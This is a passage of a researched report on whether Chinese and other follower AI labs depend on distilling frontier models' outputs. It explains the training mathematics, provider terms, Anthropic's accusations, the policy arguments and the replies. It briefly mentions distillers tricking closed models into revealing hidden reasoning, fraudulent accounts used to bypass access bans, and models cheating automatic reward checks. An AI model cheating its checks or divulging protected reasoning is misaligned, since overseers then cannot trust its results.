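# Whether follower AI labs depend on distilling frontier models' outputs

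## How one lab trains its model on another's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher). AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It became controversial when companies accused rivals of distilling their models without permission, by buying access, collecting answers in bulk and training competing models on them.

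Frontier labs are the companies with the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Followers are developers whose best models are less capable, and many of them are Chinese. Cutting off access to frontier models' outputs, or halting new frontier models, would hold followers back if their progress depends on those outputs, but would make little difference if they could do nearly as well without them.

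### From probabilities to text

Distillation predates the dispute over follower labs' use of it. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) were trying to solve a deployment problem at Google. The best results came from very large networks, or from averaging the predictions of many networks, but both took too much computing power to run for millions of users. They wanted to transfer what the large system had learned to a small one.

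Their method uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers. An image classifier assigns a probability to every label it knows. It may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still one many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. These ratios carry information about how the network generalises that the label "BMW" alone does not.

A language model works the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.09 and "Tuesday" 0.01. Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, here the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities *q* and the student's probabilities *p*:

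$$H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Now take two students that are equally sure of the right answer and differ only in their mistakes.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Tuesday | Loss against the word "Canberra" | Loss against the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

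The two students score the same when compared with the single word, but student B scores worse when compared with the full distribution, because it treats "Tuesday" as a likelier capital than "Sydney". Training on the distribution therefore corrects an error that does not show up when training on the word alone.

Since a confident teacher's small probabilities barely affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a "temperature" *T*. They divided the network's raw scores by *T* before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 2 the teacher in the example gives roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The complete loss mixes this softened target with the correct label *y*:

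$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(q^{(T)},p^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y,p^{(1)}\big)$$

The factor *T*² compensates for softening, which shrinks the training signal by about the same factor. A small weight *λ* on the correct label worked best. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match a large network's softened outputs. The large network made 67.

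A company that buys access to Claude or GPT does not get this distribution. It sends a prompt through an API, the paid interface that connects one company's software to another's model, and receives text, which in the example is "Canberra". Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the technical form of knowledge distillation is impossible through an API because the provider does not expose the information it needs. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training that this is one reason the method thrives inside a single lab's family of models.

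The outsider's remaining option is to train the student to predict the teacher's text. For a prompt *s* and a teacher's response *u*, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_j \log p(u_j \mid s, u_{<j})$$

that is, the student's surprise at each token of the response, given everything before it. Lambert derives this as an approximation to the full method, with one response standing in for the teacher's whole distribution over possible responses. Some of the lost information is recoverable at a price. A buyer who put the Australian question a hundred times would get "Sydney" back about nine times. But each repetition costs money, and a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step of a long answer.

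For these reasons, Interconnects prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data", meaning training data that another model wrote at least in part. But the common term is still "distillation", and the rest of this report uses it in that everyday sense.

### Where a rival's outputs can enter

Labs train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more selective set of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training then makes the model useful. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),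 the model attempts a task, and an automatic check, such as a software test or a comparison with a known numerical answer, determines whether it succeeded. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

Worked answers are the most obvious outputs to take from a rival's model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that these have their main effect in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and midtraining, where they introduce a way of reasoning that later stages build on. Such datasets can reach about a million prompts, but their total length has grown much faster than their number of prompts. According to figures in Lambert's lecture, Stanford's Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023, while OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in 2025. The average rose from under 200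 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000, and the OpenThoughts 3 examples include written-out reasoning.

A lab can also use a frontier model to write the questions, since the model can produce new tasks from a few seed examples. According to the natolambert post, finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of the job, especially prompts that come with an environment where a model can act and a program can check the result. The student can use these tasks without the teacher's answers because it can attempt them on its own.

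Labs also use models to grade work that has no automatic check, such as an essay or a museum exhibit plan. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt, and have a model score each attempt against it. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement at between one and ten dollars or more, and that of a model's judgement at under a cent. A rival's model could do the scoring, and Anthropic has accused one Chinese lab of using Claude this way. Lambert doubts that this matters much, because outside graders give a messy signal and reinforcement learning needs so many judgements that a follower could not afford to use the strongest models.

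One use of another model is to clean existing data. The model reads through the data, discards the bad parts and rewrites the rest, processing many tokens to produce a few good ones. By Interconnects' estimate, most distillation is of this kind, and many different models can do it.

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on its own attempts. Interconnects stresses that another model's text cannot replace these attempts, so a follower must generate them with its own model, which takes most of the computing power (compute) used in this stage.

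Errors can compound in long answers when a student model has trained only on a teacher's text, because it has seen only the situations that the teacher gets into. Once the student writes a slightly odd token, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and is more likely to err again. If the student departs from the teacher at a rate *ε* per step, a standard analysis of imitation learning allows the total error over *L* steps to grow as *εL²*. If the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, the bound falls to *εL*. Doubling the length of an answer can therefore quadruple the error in the first case but only double it in the second. Lambert cautions that this analysis is more an analogy than a theorem for language models.

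There is a form of distillation that supplies such corrections. The student writes, and the teacher scores every token by how much likelier it finds that token than the student does:

$$A_t = \log q(a_t \mid s, a_{<t}) - \log p(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})$$

where *a* is the student's text. This on-policy distillation has become popular, but it needs the teacher's probability for words that the student chose. A lab has that for its own models. Anyone can compute it for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, provided the tokens match. A customer who receives only text from a closed model cannot.

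### Why labs hide the reasoning

Since late 2024, the most valuable output has been the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of problems with a single attempt, compared with an average of 12 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

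The answer to a problem on that exam is a single whole number. A student model trained on the number alone gets a signal from only a token or two and learns nothing about how to reach it. The trace may contain thousands of tokens that show the model splitting up the problem, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Lambert's post says that SFT data of this kind would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens.

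OpenAI showed o1 users a summary instead of the raw trace, citing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to keep an uncensored trace that it could monitor for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. Anthropic never shows customers Claude's raw reasoning, only a summary, and on many models it omits even the summary by default. It also encrypts the reasoning, with the stated aim of preventing distillation. Google stopped displaying Gemini's traces, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

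Because labs now hide the reasoning traces of closed models, some distillers try to trick those models into revealing them. Lambert observes that others turn more often to open-weight models, which anyone can run and whose traces are fully visible.

### What the providers allow

Distillation often breaks no rules. Frontier labs routinely train their smaller models on the outputs of their larger ones, and several labs now train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and code, then distill them into one model.

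A lab that buys Claude's outputs owns them under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, but it may not use the service to train a competing AI model without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits training models for uses such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, but forbids training models such as general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic gives both commercial and safety reasons for the restriction. It says that a model trained on Claude's answers does not come with Claude's safeguards, and that Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it.

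The other two providers have similar rules. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions for classifiers and similar tools that the customer keeps to itself, and for customising OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* applies the same ban to ordinary users. Developers who accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) agree not to use the service to build competing models, and not to try to extract or replicate the models behind it.

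These clauses apply to American start-ups and Chinese labs alike. All three companies also restrict access by region, so a developer in an unsupported country breaks the terms just by using the models, even if it never trains on their outputs. Enforcement has been selective. According to Interconnects, American academics and open-model builders worried about the training clauses in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded in 2024, with no action against any of the smaller builders.

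### Three ways to depend on a teacher

A follower may rely on frontier outputs because making equivalent data with its own models, chips and hired experts would cost more. Interconnects describes API access as a shortcut to more compute, because a lab that cannot obtain or finance a large cluster can pay by the token to use somebody else's. The alternative is expensive. The Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data, and could do so only because it had research credits and time on a public supercomputer.

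A follower may instead rely on a frontier model's outputs for speed. A lab entering a new field has to work out what a good solution looks like, and a frontier model's answers provide a first draft. Lambert's post uses the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A follower could quickly build an initial SFT set by collecting physics prompts and a frontier model's answers to them. It would still need a long period of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning. Without the frontier model, it would start later but might well reach the same result.

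The strongest claim is that a follower cannot reach a given level without the outputs, because it has no other way to produce data as good. A follower in that position stops near its teacher's level. But a student can pass its teacher in at least some cases. Interconnects points to a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus line, and credits much of that lead to training on unfinished versions of Opus. However, Anthropic had access to both models, which a follower working from an API does not.

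Without the frontier model's outputs, a follower that depends on them for cost would spend more, and one that depends on them for speed would take longer. A follower that depends on them for level would never reach that level, since by definition the money and time available to it could not make up for the missing teacher. Dependence for cost and dependence for speed can turn into each other. For example, a lab that needs more compute but has a fixed number of chips must run them for longer, which delays its model.

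Researchers can try to measure a follower's lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and the follower's model reaching it. This requires a common scale. The most widely used one for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. If a frontier model first reaches a certain score in January and a follower matches it in August, the lag is seven months.

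A follower's lag in months depends on both its gap in points and how fast the frontier is climbing. A follower 6 points below the frontier is six months behind if the frontier has been climbing 12 points a year, but only three months behind if it has been climbing 24. The lag can therefore shrink or grow because the leaders changed pace, even if the follower did nothing new.

Faults in the underlying tests also affect the scale. According to Interconnects, Chinese labs approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. A seven-month lag is equally consistent with all three kinds of dependence, because it measures how long the follower took with whatever help it had, not how long it would have taken without that help.

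## The view that followers depend on frontier outputs

Anthropic has made the fullest public case that Chinese labs owe their position near the frontier to American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. US officials and some commentators have made related arguments, though they disagree about how much the labs gain and what to do about it.

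### Anthropic's argument

For several years the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese labs have still released models not far behind the frontier, and some observers conclude that the restrictions have failed because good engineering can make up for missing chips.

Anthropic thinks these observers have misread the evidence. Developing a new ability takes expensive research, including many failed experiments. But once a model has the ability, a competitor who can query the model can collect examples of it, and so acquire the ability faster and more cheaply than by developing it alone. Anthropic says the three labs did this, concentrating on the abilities that most set Claude apart: coding, using software tools and reasoning through tasks as an agent. It concludes that their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from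 American models. In its view, observers who cannot see the extraction credit the labs' ingenuity instead, and so underrate the chip restrictions.

Anthropic adds that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. The teacher model runs on the provider's hardware, but the follower still needs chips to train on the teacher's answers, and a base model good enough to learn from them. Chip restrictions would therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training.

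One episode suggests that followers especially value the newest teacher model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If MiniMax had thought any competent teacher was good enough, it would have had less reason to switch so quickly, although switching models is also easy.

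The phrase "in significant part" is the weak point, because Anthropic can see what leaves its own servers but not what happens in another lab's training runs. It can show that a lab collected answers about coding, but not how good the lab's model would have been at coding without them. On that question it relies partly on testimony from China. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published in May, cites a former researcher at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. It also cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the labs' business model depends.

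The claim is that follower labs depend on frontier outputs to save money and time. A lab that uses these outputs instead of building a data pipeline might still have been able to build one. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells models that compete with those of the accused labs, and a political interest because it has consistently supported chip restrictions.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists follower labs' dependence on frontier outputs among seven assumptions he considers unfounded in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. But he offers little evidence against it. He refers readers to Nathan Lambert's work and notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's standing to complain about copying, but it isn't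 evidence about how much the labs gained from distillation.

### What a lead of 12 to 24 months implies

In the May paper, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs have talented researchers but too few chips, and that they stay close to American labs through two workarounds. They get restricted chips by smuggling them or using data centres abroad, and they get access to American models despite the providers' bans. Anthropic estimated that the current US lead was "at least several months". It said the lead in 2028 might be 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies blocked both workarounds, but only a few months if Washington did not block them and also loosened its chip restrictions.

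If "several months" means six, closing both routes would lengthen the lag by 6 to 18 months over roughly two years, or by 3 to 9 months a year. Each year, a follower would therefore make only three to nine months' worth of the frontier's progress. Anthropic's range thus implies that Chinese labs without either workaround would advance at a quarter to three quarters of the leaders' pace. That would be a severe handicap, but they would still reach each level eventually.

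Anthropic does not say how much of this slowdown would come from losing access to the models and how much from losing the chips. Measuring dependence on outputs requires knowing how far behind labs would be if they kept their chips but lost access to the models. Anthropic gives no figure for that case, and says only that curbing distillation could "materially extend" the lead. It seems to attribute more of the slowdown to chips. It calls them the most important ingredient in AI development and says that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant without enough of them.

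The contributions of chips and distillation may not be cleanly separable, because Anthropic describes the relation between them in two ways. It says that distillation blunts the effect of chip restrictions, which makes the two partly interchangeable. If so, restricting only one would achieve little while labs could rely more on the other, and most of the gain would come from restricting both. But Anthropic also says that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute. In that case, chip restrictions alone would deliver much of the benefit, because labs without enough chips could not make good use of the answers they collected.

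Access to frontier models is also useful for more than distillation. Anthropic says Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own research. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug in training software is relying on a frontier model without training anything on its outputs. If a lab lost access, part of any slowdown would come from losing this help.

### The "main reason" and the free-riding argument

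The US government has gone further than Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House science office alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official familiar with those talks later told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this in the same Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026, on AsiaOne), saying that better algorithms, data, engineering and model design had helped too. Reuters does not name any of the three sources.

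"Main reason" is a stronger claim than "in significant part" because it ranks distillation above each of those other causes. It also covers Chinese models in general, whereas Anthropic's February accusation named three labs. Kevin Xu, who has visited most of China's leading labs, including the three accused, objects to that generalization in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*. The official was explaining why a gap narrowed, so the claim is best read as being about how fast Chinese models are catching up. Washington has a political interest in the claim, because it had pressed Beijing over distillation and announced further limits on chip sales the day before Reuters published.

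A former engineer at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, told Reuters that distillation appeals to a lab short of compute because the lab can ask an American model a difficult question once, keep the answer and train on it as often as it likes. In a 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained a Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

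Anthropic calls this free-riding because American companies pay for the research and their competitors get much of the benefit for the price of the queries. But a lab can free-ride without being dependent. It may copy an answer it could have worked out itself, because copying is cheaper.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk objects to the fraud some Chinese labs use to gain access to frontier models, not to distillation itself, which every AI lab uses. Fedasiuk argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that it would protect two or three frontier labs at the expense of every other developer. Fedasiuk therefore wants sanctions on labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale.

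Fedasiuk also thinks distillation explains less of China's recent progress than many in Washington would like to believe. DeepSeek's efficient R1 model of January 2025 owed more to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating groups of agents. Fedasiuk argues that ending the extraction would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, so the claim is only that Chinese labs depend on it for speed. Fedasiuk wants the fraud punished, but the case for that doesn't depend on the fraud having been decisive.

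### Distillation during reinforcement learning

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, also thinks distillation matters a great deal, but draws the opposite policy conclusion from Anthropic. Thompson wrote *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (2026) in July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. The article distinguishes the cost of developing a model, which is fixed, from the cost of running it, which rises with use. Distillation cuts the development cost. Thompson doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run, and so expects the frontier labs to keep their advantage. Thompson argues that American makers of open models are at a disadvantage because the frontier providers' terms stop them from distilling frontier models, while Chinese competitors can do so to cut their costs and improve their models.

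Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts, now accounts for more of a model's final ability than it used to. Thompson argues that this shift makes a frontier model's outputs matter more, because the frontier model can grade those attempts. Lambert and Brand discuss this claim in *Open models recap*, a podcast from the same month.

A grader could help most on tasks that the student cannot yet do. Suppose a student makes four attempts at a hard programming task and all four fail the final test. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training signal for each attempt is its score *r* minus the average score of the group:

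$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If attempts are scored only as pass or fail, all four score 0, so every signal is 0 and the student learns nothing. A strong model that reads the attempts might score them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, because the last one found the fault but repaired it incorrectly. The average is 0.25, so the last attempt gets a signal of +0.35 and the others get negative signals. Training then pushes the student towards the most promising attempt, even though the strong model wrote none of it.

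Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, which suggests that at least one lab has tried this. Anthropic also describes labs using frontier models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. These claims don't show that grading by frontier models has become a major source of Chinese progress, and Lambert doubts that it has.

Thompson argues mainly that followers depend on distillation to lower their costs, though better grading would also make them faster. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Thompson proposes a law that "bars terms of service that forbid distillation", at least for American companies, on the grounds that the practice is nearly impossible to stop. Thompson sells a newsletter, not an AI model, but has a political stake in the claim, because the case for such a law is stronger if distillation helps a great deal.

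### What should happen when the teacher stops improving

If followers depend on frontier outputs, they should slow down sharply once there are no better models to distill. Anthropic's forecast assumes that Chinese labs lose access while American models keep improving. If frontier development paused instead, followers could still query the last models released and use them as graders and research tools, losing only the abilities that later models would have had.

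The slowdown would therefore take time to appear. Suppose that a follower's yearly progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is

$$\text{progress} = s + kG$$

where *s* is what it would achieve alone, *G* is its gap to the teacher in points, and *k* measures how quickly it learns from a better teacher. Consider three followers, all 6 points behind a frontier that climbs 12 points a year, and all keeping pace with it. They differ only in how much of their progress is their own. Then the frontier stops.

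| Progress the follower could make alone | Points gained 3 months after the halt | Points gained 12 months after the halt | Long-run pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 3.0 | 12.0 | 12 points a year |
| 4 points a year | 2.6 | 6.7 | 4 points a year |
| None | 2.4 | 5.2 | Falls towards zero |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the assumption that a follower learns less as it approaches its teacher's level. After three months, the followers are hard to tell apart. After a year, the independent one is well past the old frontier, the partly dependent one has just passed it, and the wholly dependent one will never reach it.

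The last row corresponds to dependence for level. Neither Anthropic nor Fedasiuk asserts this, since both expect Chinese labs cut off from American models to keep advancing, only more slowly. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers came closer in their 2024 paper. According to AsiaOne, they warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced providers. On that account, a lab that spends years copying may be less able to progress alone when the frontier stops advancing.

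## The view that distillation is a replaceable shortcut

Several people who build open-weight models, or who have spent time with the Chinese labs, doubt that distillation has made followers so dependent. They accept that these labs benefit from distilling frontier models, but think a lab that lost access to Claude or GPT would lose some time and find similar training data elsewhere, because it already does most of the work behind a strong model itself. Nathan Lambert has argued this at the greatest length. Beren Millidge and Kevin Xu reach much the same conclusion by asking what the data costs and who can supply it.

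### How Lambert's position developed

When Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges looked like a small team's experiment and would have a negligible effect on its next model. He considered Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million more serious. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Interconnects estimated that these two labs had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team had about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Lambert thought ten times as many would be reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax had therefore collected enough to improve their post-training meaningfully.

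Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to these labs, or that its effect would be easy to see in the gap between Chinese and American models. Working out how to add a rival model's answers to a training pipeline is a research problem, and adding them sometimes makes the student model worse. A teacher model's advantage also fades. Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at working as an agent at the time, but Lambert expected other models to become comparable within months, which would give follower labs a choice of teachers.

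By May, Lambert was mainly worried that Washington would overreact. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argued that the real abuse was using tricks to extract models' hidden reasoning, and that the whole industry trains on other companies' outputs. Nvidia, for example, made its Nemotron models in large part by distilling Chinese open-weight ones. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

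The same post explains why a teacher model's contribution is hard to measure. A lab might use GPT to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, run the small model over a huge archive, and train a new model on the result. GPT would have helped to make the new model, but it would be hard to say how much. That uncertainty applies to both Lambert's low estimates and Anthropic's high ones.

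Lambert became more confident in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Moonshot was solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. K3's quality alone cannot settle how much distillation contributed, since people who credit distillation would also expect it to produce a good model. Moonshot's engineering is better evidence, because a lab cannot get a more efficient architecture just by collecting Claude's answers. The company says that changes to K3's architecture and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

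Replying to Ben Thompson after Thompson's July article, Lambert argued that distillation in post-training is "becoming less impactful". A few years ago, supervised fine-tuning supplied much of the improvement over the base model, so a lab with a million good answers from a frontier model could get close to the frontier. Today those answers only give the model a start, and more of its final ability comes from the lab's own reinforcement learning. He added that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

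The strongest model is often not the best teacher. In the podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert says that the leading open dataset of worked reasoning still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model. Many researchers have tried to improve on it with stronger teachers and failed, and nobody knows why. Lambert is not sure that Claude's full reasoning traces would make an Olmo model smarter. If Chinese labs have the same difficulty, losing access to the newest Claude would matter little to them. But Lambert suspects that they have found better methods than open researchers have, in which case the newest models may be more useful to them.

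Lambert and Brand also point out that anyone can distil the leading Chinese models. If distillation were enough to match Zhipu's GLM 5.2, other developers could easily catch up by training on its outputs. They have not, although GLM's weights are public and they can see its full reasoning, which the models it learned from hide. This is good evidence that distillation is not sufficient, but it does not show that a lab with good engineers and a strong base model could do as well without distillation.

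### Could a frontier model grade the attempts?

Lambert rejects Thompson's claim that frontier models make valuable graders during reinforcement learning. Lambert objects that the best models are expensive and slow, and might be no better than a grader the lab built for the purpose. A large run includes tens of millions of attempts, and Lambert recalls 20 to 40 million for the final run of one model from Thinking Machines, an American start-up. The grader has to keep up with these attempts, so labs prefer a fast model on their own chips, close to the model in training.

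The cost depends on how much the grader reads. Thompson gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If it reads 100,000 tokens for each attempt and writes a 1,000-token assessment, each assessment costs 53 cents, and grading 20 to 40 million attempts costs about $11 million to $21 million. That is a large bill, but Moonshot could perhaps afford it. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, according to Zhang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim*. Longer attempts, or several assessments of each one, would multiply the grading cost.

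The number of requests is a stronger objection than the price. Grading every attempt in such a run would take more exchanges than the 16 million that Anthropic attributed to all three labs. DeepSeek, the lab Anthropic accused of using Claude as a grader, had 150,000 exchanges, which would cover less than 1 per cent of the attempts. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or preparing its own grader.

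Lambert's reply does not fully answer Thompson, who wrote that frontier models save Chinese labs from building reinforcement learning environments from scratch. A lab can reuse each environment many times, so creating tasks takes far fewer requests than grading attempts. If frontier models write these tasks well, distillation could remain valuable even as imitating their answers matters less.

### Buying solutions from people or from models

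Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that Western labs also distil, from human experts. Data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in fields such as mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Western labs train on these solutions, and Chinese labs train on the outputs of Western models. Millidge thinks Chinese labs choose models over experts because models are vastly cheaper and nearly as good, and says Zyphra makes the same choice.

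On this view, a follower lab uses frontier models' outputs mainly to save money. China has plenty of experts who could write solutions as good as the models', so its labs could pay them instead, at a higher cost.

Millidge also thinks the solutions matter less than critics suppose, because they mainly give a model a "cold start", meaning enough initial skill to succeed occasionally when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) begins. The large gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts. A lab without worked solutions could have its model try each problem many times, keep the attempts that pass an automatic check, train on those and repeat. DeepSeek reported training an early reasoning model by reinforcement learning without a cold start.

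This substitute uses more compute. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it needs on average 1/*p* attempts to produce one correct solution:

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts per correct solution |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 100 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 |
| 0 | None will succeed |

If a teacher's examples would raise a model's success rate from 1 to 10 per cent, a lab without them needs ten times as many attempts to collect its first solutions, although the difference shrinks as its model improves. If the model never succeeds, more attempts do not help, and the lab needs easier problems or another source of solutions.

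Millidge replies that labs rarely struggle to get a first success. They have more trouble building varied tasks, preventing the model from cheating the automatic checks, and keeping large training runs stable, and Millidge says they have to develop these skills themselves. This argument is convincing for areas such as mathematics and coding, where current models already solve many problems. The cold start matters more in fields where the follower's model almost always fails, which are also where a follower can learn the most from a frontier model.

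### A shortage of data

Xu attributes distillation to a lack of good data. Xu says that independent Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have few data sources of their own, while labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed, can use data from the rest of the business, much as Google can use YouTube. Xu therefore expects the independents to rely more on distillation and to suffer more without it.

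The independents have had little alternative at home. According to Interconnected, China had no full equivalent of the American data companies, and one lab that tried Chinese vendors found their work too poor to use. Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited* recounts a meeting in April at which three Moonshot researchers said they were short of data, and that a shortage of compute made it "unlikely" that they would catch up with the American frontier.

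Xu does not think the data shortage would last. Selling training data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese companies would supply it if the labs wanted to buy. By July, Lambert was hearing about new Chinese suppliers. Losing distillation would be "a temporary setback for some labs".

But some of those labs are China's best. Lambert's July ranking of developers by their strongest model puts two independent labs, Moonshot and Zhipu, third and fifth in the world, and Alibaba eighth. If Xu is right about who relies on distillation, a cutoff would most hurt the Chinese labs nearest the frontier, and China's gap to the frontier would widen even if Alibaba and ByteDance were unaffected.

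Xu's two groups may also be less distinct than they look. Xu noted that Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the labs inside large companies, but by July, Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3* listed Alibaba among the labs that American companies had accused.

Xu has also suggested to Lambert that allowing some distillation might help keep Chinese labs behind, because they would not learn the techniques needed to take the lead. Cutting them off would then give the United States a short-term advantage but strengthen its competitors in the long run. This is in tension with the idea that the setback would be brief, because the more a lab has avoided learning to make its own data, the longer it will need to learn.

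### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials deny that their companies rely on distillation. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce pointed to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). This helps its case only if the interval was too short to distil the American model. Otherwise, a short interval is what successful copying would produce. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, whom Liu quotes, does think Moonshot had too little time to train on its rivals' latest models, and that distillation alone could not explain K3's performance.

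The ministry's second statement in September, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), calls distillation a neutral method that helps models learn more efficiently and countries close development gaps. It again rejects the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation. The two statements are compatible if distillation is useful but not necessary, though neither gives evidence of how useful it is.

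Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied distilling American models and credited K3's progress to three of the company's own technologies. One is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Huang told reporters that with this optimizer, Moonshot gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. The other two improve how the model handles long inputs and passes information between its layers. Even if all three are as good as Huang says, Claude's outputs could still have helped in post-training.

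Only one of the Chinese replies discusses in any detail what a cutoff would do. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a shortcut that cannot replace deeper innovation. It predicts that American restrictions could suddenly raise the cost of the late stages of training and leave labs short of good synthetic data. It also predicts that the pressure would speed up the labs' own research in the longer term. This is close to Xu's view, but it is a forecast without figures.

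*Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, makes its case against distillation largely by quoting Lambert, so it adds little independent support.

### How long would the setback last?

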